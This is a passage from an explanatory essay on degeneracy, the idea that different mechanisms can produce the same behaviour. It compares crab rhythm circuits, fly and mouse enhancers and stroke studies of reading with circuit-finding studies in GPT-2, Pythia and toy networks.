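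Differences in overall scale and trade-offs between channels can hide each other. Suppose two channels do the same job, and small neurons need 6 units in total while large neurons need 12. One small neuron has 2 units of the first channel and 4 of the second, and another has 4 and 2. Two large neurons have 4 and 8, and 8 and 4. The correlation between the channels is −1 among neurons of the same size, but −0.05 across all four. Fyon and colleagues found the same effect in the dopamine neuron. The correlation between two of its calcium conductances was −0.45 when the neuron fired single spikes and 0.03 when it burst strongly, although the two channels had similar effects on firing throughout. Correcting for each neuron's overall scale reveals the trade-off again.

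To find out which parameters matter, researchers change them and check whether the behaviour survives. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 pyloric circuits, each with 27 conductances inside the neurons and seven at synapses. They randomly changed either all 27 or all seven, a thousand times for each size of change, and used a classifier trained on 1,200 hand-labelled recordings to judge whether the rhythm was still normal. Some circuits were more fragile than others, but in all 100 the rhythm was more sensitive to changes in the conductances inside the neurons than to changes in those at synapses.

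Changing 27 parameters at once could disrupt the rhythm more than changing seven, regardless of which parameters they are. To avoid this problem, the team ran a smaller test in two of the circuits, varying only two conductances at a time from zero to double their original values. The rhythm survived over 49 to 61 per cent of the range when they varied the sodium and delayed-rectifier conductances of one neuron, and over 62 to 94 per cent when they varied two synapses. Sodium and the delayed rectifier are the two largest conductances, so the rhythm might survive over more of the range with other pairs inside the neurons. Fournier and colleagues note that circuits with excitatory synapses could give a different result.

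### A different function for each animal

Bernard (2023), in *Brain’s Best Kept Secret*, puts the general point as a formula. Averaging assumes that a single law, y = f(x), holds for every animal and that measurements differ only because of error. In a degenerate system, he argues, the law is

$$y = f_i(x)$$

where i stands for one animal. His analogy is an imprecise machine that calculates square roots of 4. It gives answers near 2 and answers near −2, which average to about zero. In an experiment, x might be a drug that blocks one potassium channel and y the strength of a rhythm. If the drug weakens the rhythm by 40 per cent in half the animals and does nothing in the others, the average effect is 20 per cent, which is wrong for every animal.

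Comparisons between groups can fail for the same reason. Suppose healthy people and people with epilepsy differ in several measurements of the brain's visual system but see equally well. Bernard suggests that the two groups may occupy different parts of one set of working solutions, in which case the difference between their averages would not explain the epilepsy.

Bernard accepts that some parts, such as ribosomal proteins, are indispensable to all animals. He therefore doesn't go as far as giving each animal an entirely separate function, which would rule out general explanations. A population of models is useful because it shows what the different functions share, such as a weak synapse from LP to PY.

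A catalogue of solutions shows what could produce a behaviour, but it doesn't identify which of those solutions animals use or explain why. Jedlicka, Bird and Cuntz (2022) raise this problem in *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy*, although they favour population modelling. They propose adding a requirement that evolution plausibly imposed, such as low energy use, and keeping only the Pareto optimal neurons, those that could not improve at one task without getting worse at another. With two tasks, and under some simplifying assumptions, these neurons lie along a line between the neuron that is best at one task and the neuron that is best at the other, however many kinds of ion channel they have.

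Jedlicka and colleagues' main example is a model neuron from the medial superior olive, a part of the brainstem that helps to locate sounds. The model, based closely on experimental data, came near the best possible compromise between detecting coincident signals and saving energy. This is only one case. The idea is also hard to refute because, as they acknowledge, when neurons do not fit the prediction, a researcher can always suppose that the analysis left out a task.

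The objection is weaker when the listed solutions follow a rule. Almost all of the 164 one-spike neurons have low sodium or low potassium conductance, and this rule follows from what the two channels do. It explains why such different neurons behave alike, which the list of their conductances does not.

### Competing circuits in one language model

Searches for circuits in language models usually return a single subgraph, much as averaging returns a single neuron. Chen and colleagues, who found two nearly separate subgraphs in GPT-2, did so by changing what the search rewards. Their search gives each connection e a score σ(l_e) between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of keeping it, and adjusts these scores to reduce a total penalty:

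$$P = F + \lambda_s S + \lambda_c C + \lambda_o O$$

The fidelity term F favours subgraphs that do the task, the sparsity term S favours small ones, and the completeness term C favours those whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do it. The λ values set how much each term counts. The overlap term O is the new one:

$$O = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

E is the set of all connections, and R contains the ones an earlier search selected. Keeping a connection from R carries an extra penalty, so the search avoids it if other connections will do. On eight other benchmark tasks, this method again found pairs of subgraphs, with accuracies between 91 and 100 per cent and overlaps between 5 and 11 per cent.

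Repeating the search 20 times on the sentences about John and Mary gave subgraphs with an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent. Together they used 7,382 connections, and only 11 of these appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this small overlap as evidence that the subgraphs have no common core. But each subgraph contains only about 3 per cent of the model's connections, so 20 random subgraphs of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all 20. The 11 shared connections alone also had an accuracy of more than 90 per cent.

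Chen and colleagues then reduced these 11 connections to three that still scored 86.7 per cent. When they excluded those three from the search, they found no subgraph that scored above 80 per cent. They then searched separately on sentences that name the person who receives the drink first ("When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to") and sentences that name that person second. For each kind, they found small subgraphs that did the task without any of the three connections. Pooling the two kinds of sentence had made the three connections look essential, much as pooling people can make two brain areas look jointly necessary.

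The three connections run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one late attention head, and from that head to the output. They supply the content that the head copies but no information about where to attend, so the head has to weigh every position equally. The main remaining difference between the names is that "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the subgraph probably works by penalizing the repeated name. This works for these sentences, but the intact model, whose heads do attend selectively, may not rely on it. Jedlicka and colleagues' objection applies here too, because passing the test does not show that the system works that way.

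A stricter test also reduces the variety. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, under two requirements. When its circuits only had to favour the right name, some pairs overlapped by as little as 6.4 per cent. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, every pair overlapped by at least 34 per cent. Much of the variety in the more lenient searches may therefore come from their weak requirements. In the pyloric simulations, by contrast, most synapses could still take any strength when the rhythm had to match on 15 features.

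Chen and colleagues argue that we should expect such variety. Contributions to the residual stream add up, and there are so many possible subgraphs that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same total. If the right name scores higher by a clear margin, small differences in the total won't change the answer. They prove a version of this argument under mild assumptions. But if it holds for any large network whose parts add up this way, finding many subgraphs is weak evidence that training built many mechanisms.

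The overlap between circuits also depends on the kind of parts they are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that, with one search method on Gemma-2 models, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 when the parts were whole components. The circuits for Boolean logic and for sentences like the one about John and Mary were identical. When the parts were single neurons, the overlap was never above 0.12. A low overlap between two circuits for the same task should therefore be compared with the overlap between circuits for different tasks, found by the same method and made of the same kind of parts.

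### Every explanation of a toy network

All these searches sample from a space too large to cover fully. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks so small that they could list every candidate, as Prinz and colleagues did with their circuits. The networks were trained on Boolean functions such as exclusive-or, and one had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

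A researcher can start with the network, find a subgraph that reproduces its output, and then work out what each neuron in the subgraph computes. Méloux and colleagues tried every subgraph and found many that gave the right output on every input. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. An interpretation specifies which of a neuron's values count as 0 and which as 1, and it is consistent if each neuron then behaves like its assigned gate. They found several consistent interpretations for single subgraphs.

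Alternatively, a researcher can begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Exclusive-or has more than one:

$$a \oplus b = (a \lor b) \land \neg(a \land b) = (a \land \neg b) \lor (\neg a \land b)$$

The two formulas always give the same answer but reach it through different steps. The left formula has the same intermediate values for inputs 01 and 10, while the right one has the same values for 00 and 11. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers replace some neurons' values with those from a different input and check whether the output changes as expected under that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed perfectly in the same network, each at several locations.

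A better search could not have removed the ambiguity, because the networks are so small and the tests themselves allow it. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, though, and a task with more inputs gives a false explanation more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations need to be unique. One possible answer is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions. Those who think understanding requires a single explanation need stricter tests, or several different kinds of test.

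### Prompt families

Name order affects Chen and colleagues' core, which suggests studying prompts one at a time. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) extract a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. Their method, ACC++, starts with the components that directly affect the answer. To explain why an attention head attends to a word, it splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components and ranks them by how much they strengthen that attention. It then removes the strongest contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions join the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the components that wrote them.

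ACC++ keeps removing contributions until the attention fails, so it should include parts that back each other up in directing a head. Ablating one part at a time misses these backups. ACC++ doesn't show whether the model's answer would survive the same removals, because its threshold applies to the head's attention.

On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the circuits for single prompts fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters followed the order of the names, which fits the result from Chen and colleagues. In Pythia, another small model, they followed finer differences in wording. The clusters differed both in which heads took part and in the signals those heads received. Similarly, the same components took part across four languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. A search that pools all the prompts would blend these clusters into one circuit.

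Pooling also affects how researchers score a circuit. They usually measure faithfulness by comparing the circuit's average score gap with the whole model's, as Wang and colleagues did for their 26 heads. If the whole model has a gap of 4 on every prompt, a circuit with a gap of 7 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half averages 3.5. That circuit counts as 87.5 per cent faithful, although it doesn't match the model on any prompt.

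Counting right answers can also hide failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), a model chose the wrong name on 463 of 42,584 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 98.9 per cent of the prompts and reproduce none of its errors. The paper therefore scores agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets wrong, and searches for heads to add until the circuit reaches a threshold on both measures. This test is demanding because the circuit must account for the model's errors as well as its correct answers.

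### Between animals and within a model

The crab studies compare solutions across individuals, while the circuit studies compare solutions within one model. Each crab has one set of conductances at a time, and all of them work together to produce its rhythm. Marder offers evidence that the differences between crabs are real, since extreme heat disrupts the rhythm differently in each one. The two subgraphs in GPT-2 are different selections from the same parts of one model with one set of weights, and each does the task alone only when everything else is set to zero.

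Applying Bernard's formula to language models therefore requires care. For crabs, i stands for an animal, and each animal has its own f. A language model with fixed weights computes a single function, but researchers can extract different partial descriptions of it. Prompt families come closer to what Bernard meant, because the model processes them differently. However, a researcher can tell which family a prompt belongs to by reading it, whereas a crab's conductances are hidden until someone measures them.

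The nearest equivalent of a group of crabs would be many copies of one model, trained from different random starting weights and kept only if they perform alike. Franco and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia is a partial equivalent, because those models differ in design and training data as well as starting weights. Within a single model, there may be no single answer to which of two subgraphs it "really" uses, because both are present in every run and add to the same residual stream. An experimenter can measure how much each one contributes on a given prompt.

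## Changing conditions until equivalent parts behave differently

The two subgraphs of GPT-2 that complete the sentence about John and Mary are equally accurate, but they could be either interchangeable or different mechanisms that agree on sentences of that kind. However often two parts agree, they may still behave differently under some untested condition, and finding one such condition proves that they are not copies. Biologists who suspect degeneracy therefore look for one by disturbing the system with heat, acid, hormones or mutations.

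### Heating the crab's rhythm

Changing the temperature is a good way to disturb the pyloric circuit, whose conductances vary severalfold between crabs, because it affects every protein in the circuit at once. Crabs also face temperature changes in nature, because their bodies are as warm as the water around them. In shallow water in summer, *Cancer borealis*, the species used in most of these experiments, can experience temperatures from 8 to 24°C within a day.

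Biologists describe how strongly a process depends on temperature by its Q10, the factor by which its rate rises when the temperature rises by 10°C. If the rate is $r_1$ at temperature $T_1$ and $r_2$ at $T_2$, then

$$Q_{10} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^{10/(T_2 - T_1)}$$

In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) cite Q10s for ion channels that range from 1.5 to almost 100. A Q10 is the factor by which a quantity changes when the temperature rises by 10°C, so warming ought to put the channels out of step with one another. When the researchers warmed seven preparations from 7 to 23°C, the rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each neuron kept its place in the cycle. The points in the cycle at which the neurons started and stopped firing had Q10s between 0.94 and 1.04, where 1 means no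 change.

This stability is not automatic. Tang and colleagues also simulated 1,270 pacemaker neurons with different conductances, all of which fired in bursts at 23.5°C. They then cooled the simulated neurons, with a Q10 of 2 for the opening and closing rates of every channel. Only 60.5 per cent kept bursting over the whole temperature range and sped up steadily with warmth. The others stopped bursting at some temperatures or slowed down as they warmed, and one switched its firing pattern twice. Whole circuits are harder still to keep stable. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes models with 31 conductances and 24 Q10 values, for which a random search has virtually no chance of finding a combination that works across temperatures. An optimisation procedure found such combinations for 36 circuits.

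Marder argues that evolution has produced the matching sets of conductances that crabs need. If so, differences between crabs are hardest to see at the temperatures where they normally live. Above that range the rhythm breaks down, which researchers call a crash. Marder describes recordings from nine crabs, five kept in cold water and four in warm. All had regular rhythms at low temperatures, but as the temperature rose, each crab's rhythm became irregular in a different way.

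These recordings don't prove that the conductances caused the differences, since an unstable circuit might also break down differently from one trial to the next. Simulations make it more likely that the conductances were the cause. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the crab's pacemaker neurons, heated them from 7 to 31°C, and built models with similar sensitivity to temperature. Models that behaved almost identically at 11°C behaved very differently when hot. They crashed in two different ways, both resembling what the real neurons did, and a model's settings at 11°C determined which way it crashed.

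Comparing crashes also requires a way to describe irregular rhythms, for which the usual measurements, such as cycle length, lose their meaning. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) divided recordings from 426 crabs into 94,844 stretches of 20 seconds. Some crabs had been exposed to heat or unusual pH, and some circuits had lost the incoming nerve that modulates them. An algorithm placed similar firing patterns close together on a map, and the team labelled the regions by hand. About 57 per cent of the stretches were regular. Most of the rest fell into a limited set of recognisable failures that differed between crabs, such as a silent LP neuron alongside PD neurons that still fired in bursts.

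A second stress can make a circuit less robust to the first. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed circuits from 11°C in steps of 2°C at normal, acidic and basic pH. They saw few obvious differences until the circuits were close to crashing, but those at either pH extreme crashed at lower temperatures.

An animal's history also affects how its circuit responds to heat. Marder compared the laboratory's records from several years and found that circuits from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31°C, whereas those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had robust rhythms at that temperature. At 11°C the crabs from all four years looked normal. Stein, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, kept two other species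 in warmer water for at least two months. Their rhythms then withstood higher temperatures, but one of the species became less tolerant of cold. A difference that appears under heat is therefore real, but it may reflect where the crab has been living rather than a lasting difference in how its circuit works.

### Changing one conductance at a time

Heat can reveal that circuits differ but not which conductances are responsible. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) studied this problem in a simpler simulated circuit, in which two neurons inhibit each other and take turns firing. Their 750 model neurons could form 281,625 pairs, about half of which worked with some choice of synapse strengths. In all 7,690 working circuits they studied in detail, the two neurons burst half a cycle apart, to within 3 per cent of a cycle, although the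 circuits' conductances varied widely.

They then raised or lowered each of the seven conductances inside one neuron in 15 steps and measured how close the timing stayed to the original. The average closeness over all the steps is the circuit's stability score, θ, for that change. Circuits with nearly the same normal output had very different scores. For a change to two conductances at once, Onasch and Gjorgjieva fitted a formula to the two single scores:

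$$\theta_{1,2} = (\alpha\theta_1 + \beta\theta_2)^{\gamma}$$

where α, β and γ are constants estimated from the simulations. They also found that particular combinations of conductances predict how a circuit will respond to a given change, even when the other conductances are unknown. An experimenter could in principle work backwards from the responses to the hidden conductances, though they have shown this only for simulated circuits.

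### Two circuits for one chewing rhythm

In the same crab ganglion, a different set of neurons produces the gastric mill rhythm, which drives the teeth in the crab's stomach. An experimenter can start it by stimulating a neuron called MCN1 or by bathing the ganglion in a small protein called CabPK. The two methods produce rhythms that look alike but arise from different cellular and synaptic mechanisms. Because researchers already know the mechanisms differ, they can use the two versions to check whether a disturbance reveals the difference.

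Powell and colleagues (2021) tried two disturbances, a hormone called CCAP and a sensory neuron called GPR, which responds to muscle stretch. *Degenerate circuits use distinct mechanisms to respond similarly to the same perturbation*, a study of the same two rhythms, describes the effects on the two phases of chewing, protraction and retraction:

| Disturbance | Rhythm started by MCN1 | Rhythm started by CabPK |
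|---|---|---|
| Hormone CCAP | longer protraction | shorter retraction, so a faster rhythm |
| Sensory neuron GPR | longer retraction | longer retraction |

If the experimenters had tested only the sensory neuron, they would have found no sign that the mechanisms differ. The two rhythms responded to GPR in the same way, even though it acts through different synapses in each. The hormone affected the two rhythms differently, even though it activates the same current in the same neuron in both. An experimenter could easily have predicted the opposite, with the hormone producing matching responses and the sensory neuron producing different ones. Similar responses to one disturbance are therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism, even when the disturbance acts directly on the circuit.

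### Enhancers under stress

Geneticists have used the same strategy on developing embryos to study enhancers, stretches of DNA that do not code for proteins but control when and where a gene is active. Proteins bind to an enhancer and raise the activity of its gene, which may be some distance away on the chromosome. Many genes that guide development have several enhancers, some of which switch the gene on in much the same cells at the same time. Geneticists call the one near the start of the gene the primary enhancer and the more distant ones shadow enhancers.

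In *Phenotypic robustness conferred by apparently redundant transcriptional enhancers*, Frankel and colleagues (2010) deleted two distant enhancers of shavenbaby, a fruit fly gene that directs the growth of tiny hairs on the larva. At moderate temperatures, the larvae had only minor defects in their hair pattern, but those that developed in extreme heat or cold lost many hairs. The team repaired the defects by adding a copy of the gene controlled by one of the missing enhancers, so the defects came from losing the enhancers rather than from an unrelated effect of the deletion. Removing one of the fly's two copies of wingless, another gene that the hair pattern depends on, also made the deletion harmful.

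Perry and colleagues (2010), in *Shadow enhancers foster robustness of Drosophila gastrulation*, removed the primary enhancer of a gene called snail and left the shadow enhancer in place. Flies need snail when part of the embryo's outer layer folds inwards to form internal tissues. At normal temperatures, the folding still happened. At higher temperatures, snail was sporadically inactive where it should have been active, and the folding was disrupted. The same happened at normal temperatures in embryos with less Dorsal, a protein that activates snail.

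These experiments show that an apparently dispensable enhancer matters under stress, but not that the two enhancers behave differently. Suppose a tissue needs 50 units of gene activity and each of two enhancers supplies 60, so either one is enough. If heat cuts the output of each to 40, one enhancer falls short while two together supply 80. Two identical enhancers would give this result, so a loss that appears only under stress is compatible with redundancy. To establish degeneracy, an experimenter would have to delete each enhancer in turn and find a stress that makes one deletion worse than the other.

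*Enhancer redundancy provides phenotypic robustness in mammalian development* (Osterwalder et al., 2018) provides evidence for this kind of addition in mice. Osterwalder and colleagues made 23 deletion lines and crosses, covering enhancers near seven genes that limbs need to develop. None of ten single deletions noticeably changed the limbs, but deleting two enhancers of the same gene produced visible defects. A mouse embryo develops at its mother's nearly constant temperature, but it can still be stressed genetically. In mice whose target gene was already less active, even single deletions caused abnormal limbs. The researchers concluded that the enhancers buffer one another by adding to the gene's total activity. Their survey of 29 developing mouse tissues suggests that genes commonly have several enhancers with similar activity.

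### Copying rare and common words

The closest counterpart in language models is Bayat Makou and colleagues' study of copying, in which only the frequency of the words changed.

Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model must then predict the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, defined by how often a word occurs in the models' training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so the team used only lower-case words and matched their lengths across bands. The 75 circuits come from three searches in each condition on each of five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

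Bayat Makou and colleagues used a search method called ACDC, which removes connections one at a time by replacing each one's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, in which the repeated words are random. They used the mixed condition to choose the threshold for discarding a connection, so that they could not tune it to any one band.

The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in all but the smallest model the circuits for rarer words were larger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7 per cent on rare words. From these results alone, one might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different means.

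To check, the team began with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the connections specific to one band. If these connections did something that only their own band needed, they should improve accuracy there and not elsewhere. Transfer efficiency compares the two gains:

$$TE = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition where the search found the connections}}$$

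A value of 1 means that the connections help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means that they are specialised.

| Parameters | Accuracy of the core alone, as a share of the full circuit's | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 160 million | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410 million | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
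| 1 billion | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random connections gained less than 3 points. The small advantage on a circuit's own condition disappeared when the team set the discarded connections to zero instead of giving them values from corrupted prompts. However, this harsher method left the larger models barely able to do the task.

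The core became less adequate as the models grew, but the larger models did not necessarily have less in common across conditions. In models larger than the smallest, a looser core, made up of every connection that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, recovers nearly all of the performance. Connections found in only one condition recovered no performance by themselves, and only about 1 per cent of them appeared in all three searches.

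The transfer figures are harder to interpret because, in every model, the gain from adding a band's own connections matches the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, yet Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute almost all of that gap to connections shared by most conditions. Different sets of connections may be able to fill the same gap. Or the added set may have included some connections that other bands also use, and that would make high transfer less surprising.

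A separate test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the circuits. The team copied the model's internal state at the last word of a prompt from one band into a run on a prompt from another, then checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In all but the smallest model, it did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and crossing between bands changed the rate by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The one real effect of frequency was that the models reached their answers in later layers when the words were rare. This also happened in the intact models, so the searches had not created it.

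Whether researchers can detect differences between seemingly equivalent circuits depends on how they score them. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected connections. Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the universal core by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. Such generous scoring can make an incomplete circuit look as good as a complete one, which makes comparing them uninformative.

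### Would the tests have noticed a difference?

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists unless the method can detect a real one. The crab experiments had a known difference to test this on in the gastric mill, and Bayat Makou and colleagues had one in the small transformers trained on two rules. The first token of each prompt selects the rule. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

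Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the team separately ablated the attention heads and the MLPs in the upper three layers. In six models, ablating the heads damaged copying but not the table, and ablating the MLPs damaged the table but not copying, so the two rules depended on different parts. In these six, the overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.14 expected from their size alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, compared with at least 0.81 between frequency bands.

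The control is convincing for differences as large as that between looking something up in the prompt and recalling it from memory. It doesn't show whether the method could distinguish two similar ways of copying, which is what degeneracy in a real model might look like. In the copying study, the transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The circuits also consist of connections between whole components, so two circuits could use the same connection at different positions in the text, or different features inside one component, and the test would not detect the difference.

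Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on grammatical agreement, in which the model must choose "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. Transfer efficiency was between 94 and 99 per cent, and only one of the five models had a reliable advantage, of 1.9 points, on the band where the search took place. They have therefore tested two tasks, one family of models and essentially one kind of variation. They also distinguish three possible reasons why circuits vary: the search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may do the same job, or the model may contain independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two, but they note that evidence specific to independent pathways would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way.

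### How wide the range has to be

The crabs' circuits diverged and the models' circuits did not, but the crabs were tested closer to failure. Crabs with different conductances behaved alike from 7 to 23°C and differed near the point of failure. The four larger Pythia models chose the right word at least 92.9 per cent of the time in every frequency band, so none of the bands brought them close to failure. The smallest model chose correctly only 30 to 67 per cent of the time and had the lowest transfer efficiency. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that noisier searches may explain the low efficiency, which is plausible, but this was also the only model tested in conditions like those of a crab near its temperature limit.

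The circuits' mistakes hint at something similar. For the four larger models, two circuits agreed on whether they got a given prompt right in 78 to 93 per cent of cases, and agreement was no better within a band than between bands. That sounds high, but accurate circuits will agree often by chance. If two circuits each have accuracy p and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

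$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The average accuracies of the circuits in these models ranged from 88 to 96 per cent, which gives 79 to 92 per cent agreement. The circuits may therefore be failing on largely different prompts, but this comparison of ranges can't confirm it. The mistakes may also come from whatever each search happened to cut. Comparing the individual errors would show whether a circuit fails on the same prompts, and with the same wrong words, as its supposed equivalents.

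Simply adding conditions is an inefficient way to get certainty. Suppose an investigator draws n conditions at random from the range of interest and finds no divergence in any of them. The largest share s of separating conditions that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, satisfies

$$(1-s)^n = 0.05$$

With five conditions, s is 45 per cent, and it takes 59 conditions to bring it below 5 per cent. The frequency bands were also not a random sample of conditions, since they differ in only one respect.

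A better approach is to choose conditions that can reveal differences between the circuits. A good set would extend to the point where the circuits begin to fail, but not far beyond it. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a version of their task in which the target came before the five words instead of after them, and the model they tested scored zero, which left nothing to compare. The set should also include changes inside the model, such as noise in the residual stream or the ablation of an earlier head, because the gastric mill circuits behaved alike under one disturbance and differently under another. It should also include inputs for which the rival mechanisms, if there are two, would produce different answers, as the two rules did in the positive control.

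If two circuits give the same answers and make the same errors across the conditions tested, an investigator can reasonably call them one mechanism over that range, down to the smallest difference the tests could detect. On the present evidence, Pythia models have one mechanism, at the level of connections between components, for copying short sequences of words of varying frequency. It is untested whether this holds in long documents or when two earlier passages suggest different continuations.

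Such a test would be easy to write for the sentences about John and Mary. The connections that Chen and colleagues' subgraphs share probably work by penalising the name that occurs twice. In "Mary and John went to the shop, Mary was thirsty, and John gave a drink to", both names occur twice. A subgraph that relies only on repetition would have no basis for choosing between them, but one that also tracks who is giving the drink would still predict "Mary".

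## Combining lesions with recordings to find alternative routes to an answer

Finding a condition that separates two mechanisms shows that they differ, but not which one produced a given answer or whether the other could have taken over. Neuroscientists who study people have fewer tools for this problem than crab researchers, because they can't heat a volunteer's brain or remove part of it. Instead, they scan healthy people and test patients who have lost part of the brain to a stroke. Cathy Price and Karl Friston of University College London worked out why each kind of evidence misses alternative routes and how to combine the two.

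### What scans and strokes each leave out

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It shows which areas become more active during a task, including any that contribute nothing to it. Damage from a stroke shows whether an area is necessary for the task. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how researchers once planned to combine the two methods. They would use lesions to find the areas necessary for a task, scans to find the areas sufficient for it, and both to find the areas that were necessary and sufficient.

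Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explained why the plan fails when people can do a task in more than one way. Suppose systems A and B can each do the task alone. If a healthy person uses both at once, a scan shows one large active network but doesn't show that either system would be enough. If a stroke destroys only A, the patient still performs well, and a neurologist may conclude that A plays no part in the task.

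A little notation makes the logic exact. Call a set of areas sufficient if it can do the task alone and none of its areas can be spared. If the sufficient sets are $S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_k$, the necessary areas are the ones that all the sets share:

$$N = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \cdots \cap S_k$$

A lesion abolishes the ability only if it damages every sufficient set. Suppose a person can read through areas V, W and M or through areas V, P and M. Then V and M are necessary. Losing W or P alone leaves reading intact, but losing both abolishes it. If the sets have no area in common, N is empty, so no area is necessary for the task, however many are active in a scan.

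Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, distinguish degenerate systems that are active together in one brain, systems that stay latent while another performs the task, and systems that differ from person to person, so that each brain has only one. A scan shows systems that are active together as one and does not show latent ones. As Marder warns, averaging many scans also merges systems that differ between people.

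### Reading aloud after a stroke

Reading is a good test case because psychologists already had reason to think people can do it in two ways. Readers of English can recognise a familiar word as a whole or work out its sound from its letters. They need the whole-word method for "choir", whose spelling is misleading, and the letter-sound method for an invented word such as "gromp". Some people with brain damage struggle mainly with words like "choir", and others mainly with invented words. Both groups can usually still read "chop", because either method works for it.

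Price and Friston's procedure starts with a patient who has kept an ability despite damage to an area that healthy people use for it. Researchers scan the patient during the task and compare the scans with those of healthy people. Price and Crinion (2005), in *The latest on functional imaging studies of aphasic stroke*, give a rule for interpreting the difference. If an undamaged area is less active than normal, it probably belongs to the same system as the damaged area and can no longer work with it. If it is more active than normal, it probably belongs to another system that the patient now relies on more. The researchers then look for that other system in healthy people, test patients with damage to it, and repeat the cycle until they can list the sets of areas that are sufficient for the task and the areas those sets share.

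Seghier, Neufeld and colleagues (2012) carried out most of one such cycle in *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex*. This region lies on the underside of the brain, towards the back, and is essential in most models of reading. A 49-year-old woman, AH, had lost a golf-ball-sized volume of tissue there. Four years later she could still read short familiar words, but each extra letter added about 280 milliseconds to her reading time.

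In the scanner, AH read words of three to six letters in groups of three, with 4.5 seconds per group, which was too little time for her to spell words out letter by letter. She read about 72 per cent of them correctly, and the team analysed only the correct trials so that AH and the 29 healthy readers were giving the same responses. They then used dynamic causal modelling, which fits rival wiring diagrams to the scans and scores each on how well it explains the data, with a penalty for complexity. The best of 124 diagrams linked visual areas to the areas that control speech through the left superior temporal sulcus (a groove along the side of the brain) and a neighbouring region that processes sound. Adding connections to the damaged region lowered the score. The best diagram had a probability of 0.52, which leaves a probability of 0.48 that one of the other 123 is right.

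The healthy readers also had this pathway. The best diagram for them included both the occipito-temporal region and the temporal sulcus, and the less reading and naming strengthened one pathway in a person, the more they tended to strengthen the other. One 24-year-old had very weak input to the region that AH had lost and strong input to the temporal sulcus, and she did the tasks almost perfectly. The stroke therefore probably did not create AH's route, which seems to be a normal one that most readers use alongside another.

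With those results, the list that Price and Friston's procedure aims for would look like this:

| Entry | Reading short, familiar words aloud |
|---|---|
| Routes | One through the occipito-temporal region, one through the superior temporal sulcus |
| When people use each | Healthy readers use both, in different proportions; AH relied on the second |
| When one is blocked | Without the occipito-temporal region, reading survives but is slower and less accurate; nobody in the study had lost the temporal route |
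| What they share | Visual areas at the back of the left hemisphere, and the motor areas that control speech |

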